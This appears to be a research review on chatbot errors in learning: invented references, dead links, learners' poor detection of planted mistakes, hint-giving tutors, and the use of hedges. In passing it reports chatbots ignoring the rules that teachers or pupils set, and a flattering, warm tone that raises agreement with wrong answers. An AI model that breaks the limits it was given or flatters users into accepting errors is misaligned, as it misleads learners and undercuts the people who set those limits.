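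Differences between models are easier to interpret when they all receive the same prompts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared ten models in this way, and the share of invented references ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini may have done well partly because it offered fewer references:

| Model | Real references | Invented references | Share invented |
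|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,149 | 406 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2,526 | 767 | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4,282 | 3,542 | 45.3% |

GPT-4o-mini gave more real and more invented references than GPT-5-mini, with nearly three extra invented references for every extra real one. GPT-5-mini similarly left most of the questions on SimpleQA unanswered.

*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and reports much higher rates for some of them. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. For GPT-5 it was 51%, about seven times the fabrication rate that Bernstein and colleagues measured for ChatGPT-5. Web search doesn't obviously explain the gap, because it made no consistent difference in the *GhostCite* tests. The two studies used different subjects, prompts and definitions of a bad reference, and these differences evidently affect the results so much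 that a single percentage for a model means very little.

The length of the list matters as well. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, none of the tools invented a cardiology reference in lists of ten entries or fewer. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh entry and nine of them on the same new and broad topic. Ten references are too few to establish a rule. But a model would plausibly start inventing references once it runs out of real ones, so a student who asks for twenty sources probably takes a greater risk than one who asks for five.

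A specialised tool may be safer. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every tool except OpenEvidence returned some invented citations. OpenEvidence is designed for medicine and may look up its citations in an existing collection.

#### Links that lead nowhere

Chatbots that search the web often support their claims with links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links from ten models and research agents. They counted a link as hallucinated if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may once have existed.

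The share of hallucinated links ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. These reports contained 113 links on average, so about 15 links in each probably never worked. Rao and colleagues found no sign that models that gave more links gave more reliable ones, even though a long list of sources makes a report look thorough.

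They also tested three slightly newer models on questions from 32 fields. The share of links that failed to open was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (4%) and highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (9%), with GPT-5.1 in between. These figures include real pages that have since disappeared, so they are not directly comparable with the 3–13% above. Links failed about twice as often in theology (11%) as in business (5%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17% of links in healthcare and medicine failed.

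A working link can still be a bad citation, because the page may not support the claim. Rao and colleagues didn't measure this, and Bernstein and colleagues didn't check whether the studies that ChatGPT-5 cited were relevant. Both studies therefore underestimate how many citations a student couldn't rely on.

### Where invented references end up

All of these studies examine what chatbots write, and students may remove some of the false references before handing in their work. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) warns that they may not remove enough. It notes that students increasingly use language models to help write dissertations, especially the literature review, where invented references are most likely to get in.

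Experienced researchers also miss invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined the references in papers on computing education, a field whose authors mostly teach. A manual check of 464 suspicious references found 30 fabricated ones in 14 papers. At one conference in the field, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references found rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The check was deliberately cautious, so it probably missed some, but invented references are still rare in this literature.

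Seven of the 30 were in a single paper at UKICER 2025, another computing education conference. One was titled "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education" and supposedly came from the proceedings of SIGCSE 2025. Those proceedings contain no such paper, and an online search found no trace of it elsewhere.

The evidence that a language model produced these references is circumstantial. All the confirmed examples come from recent papers and look like the references that chatbots invent, but people can make up references too. AI's role is much clearer in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Rao and colleagues cite. The court sanctioned a New York lawyer who had asked ChatGPT for earlier decisions and put ones it had invented into a brief. Rao and colleagues also mention a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University that was withdrawn from the machine learning conference ICLR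 after reviewers found AI-generated references in it.

Reviewers can't check every citation. ICLR's 2026 submissions contained about 700,000 citations, and according to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, the detection company GPTZero flagged 9,000 of them for a manual check. Some of those will be real works cited with a mistake in the details. But when reviewers miss an invented reference, it becomes part of a published paper, and a student who has never used a chatbot may copy it.

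## Can learners notice a wrong answer, and what happens when they do not?

People who are new to a subject miss most of a chatbot's wrong answers, even when they can check them and have a reason to. In the most direct test so far, adults learning statistics had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, and those who saw errors did far worse on the practice problems. It is less clear how much of this damage lasts. Students can also learn less because a chatbot does the work for them, even if all its answers are right.

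### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics, programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying, and placed it in an online learning environment similar to Coursera's. The 177 participants, who included college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook or the web whenever they liked. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports.

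These conditions should have made errors easier to catch than in ordinary study, where nobody tells students to look for mistakes or pays them for finding any. Yet learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60–66% of the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

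The course assistant at the Colorado School of Mines probably gave more than 400 wrong answers in one semester. If its users caught errors at the same rate as Li's participants, they noticed about 60.

People with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report an error. Practice accuracy fell more for women and for people who knew less statistics beforehand. These comparisons divide 177 people into small groups, so they are less certain than the overall result. The reason for the difference between women and men is unclear.

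Participants gave two main reasons for not checking the chatbot's answers. Many compared an answer with what they already knew and looked further only if the two conflicted. This works for an expert, but a beginner who knows nothing about a topic will find no conflict. A beginner who has misunderstood the topic may accept a wrong answer that fits the misunderstanding and doubt a right one that doesn't. Other participants assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, especially on new topics. Tiffany Li, who led the study, thinks chatbots' eloquent and confident style encourages this assumption. People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

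Undetected errors also lowered learners' *self-efficacy*, their belief that they can succeed at the subject. This is probably because learners who trust the chatbot blame themselves when they keep getting problems wrong.

#### How much weight the result can bear

Because Li and colleagues planted the errors, they knew in advance which statements were false and could compare the same problems with and without the errors. With an ordinary chatbot, each learner sees different mistakes, which researchers have to find before they can measure any effect.

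But planted errors can't show how often real ones do this much harm. Li and colleagues made each error about the topic being learned, so anyone who believed it was likely to get related problems wrong. Many real errors are about side details that don't matter for any exercise.

The study was also *quasi-experimental*, which usually means that people were not assigned to groups entirely at random. Li and colleagues used statistical methods to estimate the effect of the errors, but these can't adjust for differences that nobody measured. People also chose when to use the chatbot, so those who met errors may have needed more help to begin with. This could explain part of the gap of at least 30 points, but probably not most of it.

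The 15% figure counts reports, so someone who found a reply odd and checked the textbook without reporting it would count as having missed the error. The low practice scores suggest that few people did this successfully. But people solved those practice problems with the chatbot available, so the scores don't show what they would have remembered a month later.

### Children who knew the sums

Primary school pupils did much better in *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, a study by Helal, Holthaus and colleagues. The researchers took Pepper, a humanoid robot, into a classroom, where it used ChatGPT to answer mathematics questions. Most of the 77 pupils, from Years 3 to 5 (roughly ages 7 to 10), could tell the robot's right answers from its wrong ones, and this was true in every year group.

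The children probably did better than the adults because many of them could do the sums, not because they were better at judging chatbots. Pupils who answered a question correctly themselves were significantly better at spotting the robot's mistake. A child who has worked out that 7 × 8 is 56 can reject 54 without looking it up. The adults were using the chatbot to learn things they did not yet know, as students generally do when they ask one for explanations.

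### How students say they spot hallucinations

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students what hallucinations they had encountered and how they recognised them. Nearly a quarter of the comments about specific problems concerned wrong or invented sources. One student had asked for a scientist's biography and received one in which some of the dates, education and achievements were made up.

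Just over half of the students' comments on recognising hallucinations described a judgement about the reply itself, most often that it seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. The other 46% described some kind of check. Two students said they could not identify hallucinations.

Judging by feel is unreliable because an answer seems unexpected only to someone who expects something else. Some students also became suspicious when a reply gave no sources. That is reasonable, but a reply with invented sources would pass the same test.

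Of the comments that described a check, 70% mentioned something outside the model, such as lecture slides, a textbook or running the code. The other 30% mentioned going back to the same model. Some students asked the question again and took a changed answer as a sign of guessing. This is a manual version of semantic entropy, and it also misses errors that the model repeats consistently. Others asked the model for a source or for its confidence, but models often invent sources and overstate their confidence.

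Several students mistakenly believed that a model looks answers up in a database and makes something up only if the search fails. Someone who believes this may trust a detailed answer too much, because they take the detail as a sign that the search succeeded.

These accounts cover only hallucinations that students noticed, so they can't show how many the students missed. Students may also check answers less carefully than they say they do.

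### Who checks, and whether it helps

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded people's behavior instead of relying on self-reports. Their 199 participants each answered six factual multiple-choice questions alongside a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The page displayed the chatbot's answer from the start, and three of the six answers each person saw were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a web search or use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. They earned a little extra money for right answers.

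Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Of the participants, 82 visited at least one web page that was not an AI tool for each of the six questions, while 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked, although 115 participants said they checked only in certain cases, and people often mentioned that an answer had sounded wrong. Evidently, they were poor at judging which answers were wrong by how they sounded.

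People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look at other sources. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as a cause of not checking, but they measured trust after the six questions. Some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found errors.

People who visited a larger number of ordinary web pages to check the chatbot's answer were no more accurate. The odds of a right final answer were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues think that people anchored on the chatbot's answer, which they saw first, and were satisfied once one other source agreed with it.

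The choice of questions explains part of this. The researchers had the chatbot give whichever wrong answer was most common in search results. When it named Venezuela as the South American country with the most plant diversity after Brazil, for example, participants could find a Wikipedia list that also put Venezuela ahead of Colombia, the correct answer. A web search is therefore a weak check on an error that also appears online. It should work better on an invented reference, since usually no page confirms it.

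In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who said they knew more about a question's subject were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer. This doesn't contradict the result for the primary school pupils, who could work out the answers. Average familiarity in Yazan and colleagues' study was only about 2 on a scale of 1 to 7, so even those who reported more knowledge may have known just enough to find the wrong answer plausible.

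#### Does a friendly tone matter?

Half of the experiment tested the effect of tone. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, and others had a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people agree more with wrong answers. Their estimates suggest that it roughly doubled the odds of agreement both when the chatbot was wrong (2.1 times) and when it was right (1.9 times). The effect was statistically significant for wrong answers, but not for right answers or for all answers together.

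A warm tone may just make people somewhat more agreeable in general. Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. The participants were also not typical students. Their average age was 46, and two-thirds had a degree.

### Why a fluent answer seems right

A model's internal confidence can be low while its reply sounds certain. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how far this misleads readers. The researchers put multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 and trivia questions to GPT-4o, and calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its answers. Then they showed people the question and the model's explanation, without the confidence figure, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the paper's illustration, the model's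 confidence in its answer is 46%, but the reader thinks the answer is 95% likely to be correct.

The study measures two gaps between readers and models. The *calibration gap* is the difference between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well readers and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. When readers saw the models' normal explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were and were worse than the models at identifying the wrong ones.

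A second round of experiments varied the length of the explanations and opened some of them with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This is unfortunate for students, who naturally ask for more detail when they don't understand something. The longer reply may make them trust the answer more, even though it is no more likely to be right.

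Both gaps narrowed when the opening words matched the model's internal confidence. Readers were therefore willing to take the model's doubt into account, but the normal explanations did not convey it.

The size of the overestimate is less informative than its direction. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of confidence levels, so the models got only 50–63% of them right. People used to more accurate chatbots would naturally guess too high. The models are also old. But the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the effect of length, which comes from comparing different versions of the explanations. That effect also concerns how people read, which has probably changed less than the models have.

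Most of the 301 participants had no expertise in the subjects, which makes them a fair stand-in for beginners, but they were not trying to learn anything, so they had less to attend to than learners do. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) name excessive trust, cognitive overload and a focus on short-term gains as reasons why learners miss errors.

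### Mathematics classes in Turkey

In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a well-known experiment on chatbots and learning at a large high school in Turkey. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes across the ninth, tenth and eleventh grades. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, in 2025 under the title *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

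Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. A teacher first reviewed a topic on the board. The students solved practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem was very similar to one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards grades.

The classes differed only in the practice period, and the researchers assigned them to groups at random within the limits of the timetable. One group used the textbook and course notes. Another also had *GPT Base*, a version of GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT and would give the answer if asked. A third had *GPT Tutor*, which used the same model with extra instructions to give hints without revealing the full solution. Teachers gave it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

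These are the average scores out of 100, calculated from the textbook group's average and the estimated effect of each chatbot:

| | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. With the usual margin of error, the true exam loss with GPT Base could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

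Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, although their scores were about the same as the textbook group's. So students using a chatbot can misjudge their own progress as well as the chatbot's answers.

### Was the harm due to errors or to ready-made answers?

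Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It gave the right answer in 51% of cases, made a logical error in 42%, and used the right method but calculated wrongly in 8%. So students might have done badly in the exam because GPT Base had taught them wrong methods, or because they had copied its answers and missed the practice.

Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call using the chatbot as a "crutch". They compared problems on which GPT Base was often wrong with problems on which it was usually right. They estimate that, during practice, students with GPT Base scored 36 points higher than the textbook group on a problem GPT Base always got right, but about 9 points lower on a problem where it always made a logical error. As in the statistics study, learners evidently accepted many wrong answers.

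Bastani and colleagues found no significant sign that the harm from logical errors carried over to the matching exam problems, as it should have if the errors had taught students wrong methods. They also found that arithmetic errors reduced practice scores about as much as logical ones, although high-school students should be able to catch an arithmetic slip if they read the solution. The most common message to GPT Base was a simple request for the answer, which also suggests that many students were not reading the solutions carefully.

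The copying is hard to doubt. But the evidence that errors did *no* lasting harm is weaker than it looks. At GPT Base's average error rates, the estimates divide up the loss in the exam like this:

| Part of the loss | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Using GPT Base, even if it made no errors | 3.5 |
| Its logical errors | 1.2 |
| Its arithmetic errors | 0.8 |
| Total | 5.5 |

About a third of the loss is therefore associated with errors. None of the three parts is statistically significant at the usual level, and the data are compatible with logical errors accounting for as much as 4.5 points, which would be most of the loss, or for none of it. Judging mainly by the chat records, the crutch explanation is probably right for the larger part, but the experiment doesn't rule out a real contribution from errors.

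A student who copies an answer without reading the working can't learn a wrong method from it. Errors may therefore do more lasting harm to conscientious students, who try to understand the explanation, than to those who only want something to hand in.

#### What the hint-giving version implies

GPT Tutor's exam result shows that using a chatbot in class doesn't have to reduce learning. It doesn't show which cause mattered more, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both respects. It had the correct solutions, so it rarely made mistakes, and it withheld the answers, so students had to do more of the work. Separating the causes would require another version that gave students answers that were always correct.

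Ordinary chatbots have since moved towards that version. The leading models of 2026 would get nearly all of these high-school problems right, so a student in the same experiment today would copy far fewer mistakes. But if the crutch explanation is correct, most of the loss in the exam would remain, and the student would have even less reason to suspect it.

GPT Tutor also didn't improve exam results, despite more than doubling practice scores. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, warns against concluding that well-designed AI can't help. "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering," Sungu told Dolan (2026) in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The study also covers only one school and one subject, at a time when chatbots were new to most students. Its exams came straight after the practice, so it can't show whether the loss grows or fades over a school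 year.

### Can a wrong answer help someone learn?

Herklotz and colleagues suggest that students who confidently spot a mistake in their feedback may spend longer on the question and strengthen what they know. They did not test this, but Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, ran a randomised experiment that comes close to doing so. They gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model, a second received feedback that was wrong half the time, a third received feedback that was always wrong, and a fourth received no feedback.

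People whose feedback was always wrong learned more than those who had no feedback, and so did people whose feedback was always right. Those with only wrong feedback were also more confused, spent longer on the problems and rated the feedback as less accurate. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that this group noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

That is plausible, but it is little reassurance about real chatbots. The people whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain, and their situation is more realistic than getting feedback that is always wrong. Learners soon notice when feedback is wrong every time, but they come to trust a tool that is often right, which makes its mistakes harder to spot. People who knew more mathematics beforehand were again better at recognising inaccurate feedback. The tests before and after the lessons used identical questions,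 so the gains may not extend to new problems.

The experiment is consistent with Li and colleagues' result, though the two seem to conflict. Li's participants missed most of the errors and did worse, while Steinbach's participants seem to have noticed that something was wrong and did no worse than they would have without feedback. Whether an error harms a learner probably depends a great deal on whether the learner notices it, and those who know the least are the least likely to notice.

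### Compared with teachers, textbooks and no help at all

Teachers and textbooks make mistakes too, and none of these studies measured how often learners catch those mistakes. A student who believes whatever a chatbot says may be just as ready to believe a printed page. But many people read the same textbook, so somebody is likely to find and report an error, while a chatbot's error may appear in a private conversation that no teacher sees.

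Learners without a chatbot often have no help at all, and even an imperfect chatbot can be better than that. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an early experiment with 274 learners, found learning gains in mathematics of 17% with hints written by ChatGPT and 1.85% without help. The gains from ChatGPT's hints did not differ significantly from those from hints written by human tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, pupils who chatted with LearnLM under a tutor's supervision also had immediate results similar to those of pupils who chatted with a human tutor.

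In the most recent study, *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) recruited 400 adults who had failed to write an equation for the fence around a field, and gave them three similar problems to practise. After each attempt, one group saw the correct equation, and another also saw a standard explanation. A third group received an additional explanation of their own mistake, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The fourth talked to a Gemini tutor that asked questions to guide them towards the answer, and resolved 64% of their errors this way.

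The guided group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the relevant test questions than the groups that received explanations, enough to move an average learner to about the 59th percentile. Asher and colleagues had predicted that guiding questions would bring no benefit, which makes the result more convincing. However, the method took nearly twice as long. Explanations of people's own mistakes were no better than the standard ones, and neither kind was reliably better than showing only the correct equation.

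This also supports the crutch explanation. Gemini received the correct equation with each problem, so every group had accurate material to learn from, and the guided group's advantage can't come from seeing fewer errors. It seems to come from having to work the answer out. The experiment doesn't show how such a tutor would do without being given the answer.

In ordinary schools the gains have been smaller. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial, in 18 middle schools, of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education website Khan Academy. Khanmigo raised standardised test scores by 0.06–0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as practice on Khan Academy without the AI, and far less than the 0.32 that human tutoring achieves on average. Students used Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and a tutor that waits for questions can't correct a misunderstanding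 that the student hasn't noticed.

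## What helps learners who cannot check the answer themselves?

Learners who can't judge an answer need a sign when a particular answer is doubtful, or someone who knows the subject to check it before they read it. Some evidence suggests that each approach works. General warnings and most lessons about AI errors can make people more cautious, but cautious learners still can't tell which answers are wrong. The study modes in leading chatbots mainly address the separate problem of students letting the chatbot do the work.

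### Shorter replies and constant doubt

Li and colleagues found that learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a planted error. They then tested two chatbots as remedies in a second experiment, published in 2026. One wrote shorter replies, and the other expressed doubt in every reply.

Shorter replies helped learners detect errors of logic but didn't lead them to use other sources more. A careful reader can find a fallacy in the text itself, probably more easily when there is less text around it. But to find out that a date or a protein's function is wrong, a learner has to check another source.

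Constant doubt led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal of doubt needs to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop relying on the chatbot. A learner who stops relying on it avoids its errors but also loses its correct explanations, and gains little unless they then open the textbook. This experiment, like the first, was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of the results.

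Developers can make replies easier to take in. *EduWild* (2026) tested the ten most-used chatbots in a collection that teachers had set up on the platform Playlab. US college students used either a copy of the original chatbot or a version that passed every reply through extra software. The software's instructions included keeping information manageable and asking for one contribution at a time. The prevalence of cognitive overload fell from 39.7% to 7.6%, and that of asking several questions at once from 27.7% to 1.1%. Fixing these pacing problems doesn't correct false statements, but it matters here because Li and colleagues give overload as one reason learners miss errors.

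### Why a hedge has to be selective

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. It hedges on 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, so it hedges on 80 wrong answers and 90 right ones. Of these 170 hedged answers, 47% are wrong, compared with about 2% of the other 830 (20 answers). A student who looks up only the hedged answers will find 80 of the 100 errors, whereas a student who looks up 170 answers at random would find about 17.

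The general formula is:

P(wrong | hedged) = w × h / (w × h + (1 − w) × f)

Here w is the share of answers that are wrong, h is the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge, and f is the share of right answers that carry one. If h and f are equal, they cancel out and the result is just w. A chatbot that hedges on everything, or at random, therefore tells the student nothing about any particular answer. The table shows how much the figures matter:

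| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 22% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | No unhedged answers |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7.5% | 0.2% |

The last row shows a problem with very accurate chatbots. The chatbot hedges as selectively as in the first row, but because it makes few errors, a student would have to check about 13 hedged answers to find one mistake. Many students would stop checking before that. To keep them checking, a more accurate chatbot has to hedge on a smaller share of its right answers.

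The first row also relies on an optimistic assumption about how well a model can detect its errors. Its hedge would have an AUROC of 0.85 as an error detector, higher than semantic entropy's average in OATML's tests. A hedge based on semantic entropy would also miss most of the errors that a model repeats every time. A student who has learned that unhedged answers are usually correct may be less likely to question them than a student who has never seen a hedge.

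### How people read a hedge

The experiments at UC Irvine come closest to testing selective hedging. Readers were better at judging answers when openings such as "I am not sure the answer is A" matched the model's internal confidence. Hedges can evidently help people who know little about the subject. But the researchers chose the wording, and an ordinary chatbot may not match its hedges to its confidence.

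Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but…", people were less confident in the system, agreed with it less and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people relied less on wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

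Even a well-placed hedge can mislead a reader who interprets it differently from how the model uses it. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. A student who trusts only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right would therefore reject an answer the model calls "likely", even if the model rates it at 80%. A percentage would avoid this misunderstanding, though OpenAI's rules tell its models to give one only on request. Hedges and percentages are also of little help if the model's confidence is inaccurate.

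#### Permanent disclaimers

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice appears beside both right and wrong answers, it can't help a student tell them apart, as the arithmetic above shows. It might still make people more careful in general, as constant expressions of doubt did in the 2026 experiment. But those appeared within each reply, where they are harder to overlook than small print at the edge of the screen.

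A stronger notice may also achieve little. Participants in Li and colleagues' first experiment missed most of the errors even though the researchers offered a bonus for reporting them. A disclaimer lets a company say it warned its users, and it may prompt a cautious student to look something up. But the chatbot still answers just as it would without the notice, so a disclaimer does not make it abstain.

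### Restricted tutors and human reviewers

A school can limit an AI tutor to the school's own course materials, which gives the model correct text to draw on so that it relies less on memory. The assistant at the Colorado School of Mines worked this way and made few errors. But GPT-4 made more errors in Munich, even with the lecturers' solutions, so supplying the material does not guarantee correct answers.

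A restricted tutor may also decline questions from outside the course. This is a limited kind of abstention because it depends on the topic, not on how likely the model is to be right. A statistics tutor might decline a question about football but still confuse ordinal with nominal variables. Students may easily mistake such refusals for evidence that the tutor declines when it is likely to be wrong.

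Chatbots don't always obey such restrictions either. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade 1,568 message turns from 61 chatbots that pupils had designed. Only 62% followed the pupils' rules well enough to pass. Many of these chatbots were made for fun, and a professional product should do better. But *EduWild* also lists breaches of the teacher's boundaries as a failure of teacher-made chatbots.

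Human review is the most dependable measure, because it doesn't require the learner to notice anything. In the LearnLM trial, tutors could correct the model's drafts before pupils saw them. A mathematics tutor can spot a wrong step that a 13-year-old would accept. But someone who knows the subject has to read every message while the pupil waits, which is impractical for a student revising alone at midnight.

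Selective hedging could reduce that work. In the first row of the table, a tutor who read only the hedged messages would read 17% of all messages and see 80% of the errors. This is only a calculation, and it depends on the model hedging as well as the example assumes. A beginner who sees a hedge knows only that something may be wrong, but a tutor can correct the answer.

### Tutors that hold back the answer

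In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini, and Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude. All three lead students through a problem with questions and hints, where an ordinary chat would usually give the solution at once. Withholding an answer is different from abstaining, because the hints still guide the student towards that answer, even if it is wrong. A student who has worked through several steps to reach an answer might trust it more than one who just read it.

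Studies of tutors that give hints offer limited reassurance about learners who cannot check the answer, because the tutors usually had the correct answers, as GPT Tutor and Asher and colleagues' Gemini tutor did. A student who opens a study mode at home usually has no answer key to give it. This hardly matters for school algebra, because current models solve nearly all such problems, but it matters more for an obscure point of history or law.

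Study modes may still reduce errors somewhat. A tutor that asks "What would you try first?" makes no factual claim, so the conversation contains fewer statements that could be false. Students who write out their own steps also have something to compare with the tutor's explanation. But a student in a hurry can leave the mode or ask directly for the answer.

In the Stevens News announcement, Tiffany Li proposes keeping chatbots away from students who are learning a concept for the first time and bringing them in later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. The finding that errors did more harm to people who knew less statistics indirectly supports this idea.

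Li and colleagues did not test this change of timing. It would also withhold the tutor when a topic is new, which is when students most need explanations, and some have nobody else to ask. A school that delays its own tutor can't stop students from using ChatGPT at home. A little knowledge may not be enough either, because it didn't protect the participants in Yazan and colleagues' study from wrong answers.

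### Lessons about chatbots' mistakes

Some US schools now teach pupils about AI by demonstrating its failures. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a training session for teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education, asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The tool labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and put a country called "Africa" where Libya should be. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants to stop children from trusting these tools too much.

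The demonstration is memorable because everyone in the room could see the mistakes. But a pupil who concludes that AI errors look ridiculous may be less suspicious of a neat paragraph with one wrong date. The district's course for middle and high school students comes closer to addressing errors that are hard to spot. It uses familiar situations, such as asking for help with a research paper, to show that a chatbot may present made-up studies in a completely confident tone. It advises students to verify every fact they get from generative AI, especially for classwork.

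#### Chatbots that secretly made errors

Ozturk and colleagues had 115 children aged 7 to 18, across three programmes, build chatbots, and planted errors in the replies without telling the children. The children wrote a purpose, a personality and rules for each chatbot, and set sliders for qualities such as how confident it should sound. They then tested their chatbots, showed them to classmates and revised them.

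Each time a child sent a message, a second model graded the child's written settings for clarity, specific limits and coherence. If any grade was low, the software rewrote the reply to make it materially wrong but still fluent. The children couldn't switch this off, and nothing on screen revealed it. The errors stopped once the settings were good enough.

Middle and high school pupils reported knowing more about hallucinations after the course. Their average awareness score rose from 0.81 to 1.35 in the younger group and from 1.04 to 1.65 in the older one, on a scale that seems to run from −2 to +2. At most 39 pupils rated themselves, on statements such as "I know how to check if a chatbot's answer is true." The survey had no comparison group, and agreeing with that statement is much easier than catching a false answer.

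Learning that a confident chatbot can be wrong didn't always seem to affect how children designed their own. Some still set theirs to sound as confident as possible. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average confidence setting was 2.68 in elementary school, 2.62 in middle school and 2.29 in high school. Ozturk and colleagues caution that age may not explain the difference, because the groups also differed in where and how they were taught. Several middle school pupils deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers, and one called them "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. Ozturk and colleagues accept that teaching children that AI can be wrong may not be enough to make them check its answers.

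Planting errors may also teach pupils something false. One pupil added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information and found that this "helped a lot". But the course software switched off the planted errors according to a grade that clearer rules could raise, so the software may have caused the improvement. Telling an ordinary model to double-check won't give it a fact it lacks. A pupil who leaves the course thinking that good instructions prevent hallucinations may trust a chatbot more than before.

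#### Does general scepticism help with a particular answer?

A pupil who learns that one answer in ten is wrong, and doubts all ten equally, is in the same position as someone using a chatbot that hedges on everything. The pupil can reject all ten and lose nine right answers to avoid one error, or accept them all, in which case the lesson made no difference. Scepticism helps only if it leads the pupil to check and the check can reveal the error. A web search may not reveal it if the same wrong answer is common online.

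A more useful lesson would teach a check that requires little knowledge of the subject. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), which uses a version of the same software for younger children, instructors put factual errors into selected replies from AI toys, and the children then compared the replies with their reading material. This gives them practice in checking particular statements against a text they can trust. It works because the adults made sure the text covered the question, and a child doing homework alone can't count on having such a text.

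References also suit this kind of lesson. A student who has never studied body dysmorphic disorder can still search for the title of a paper about it, open the link and check whether the title and authors match. This exposes most invented sources, but to find out whether a real paper supports the claim, the student has to read and understand it.

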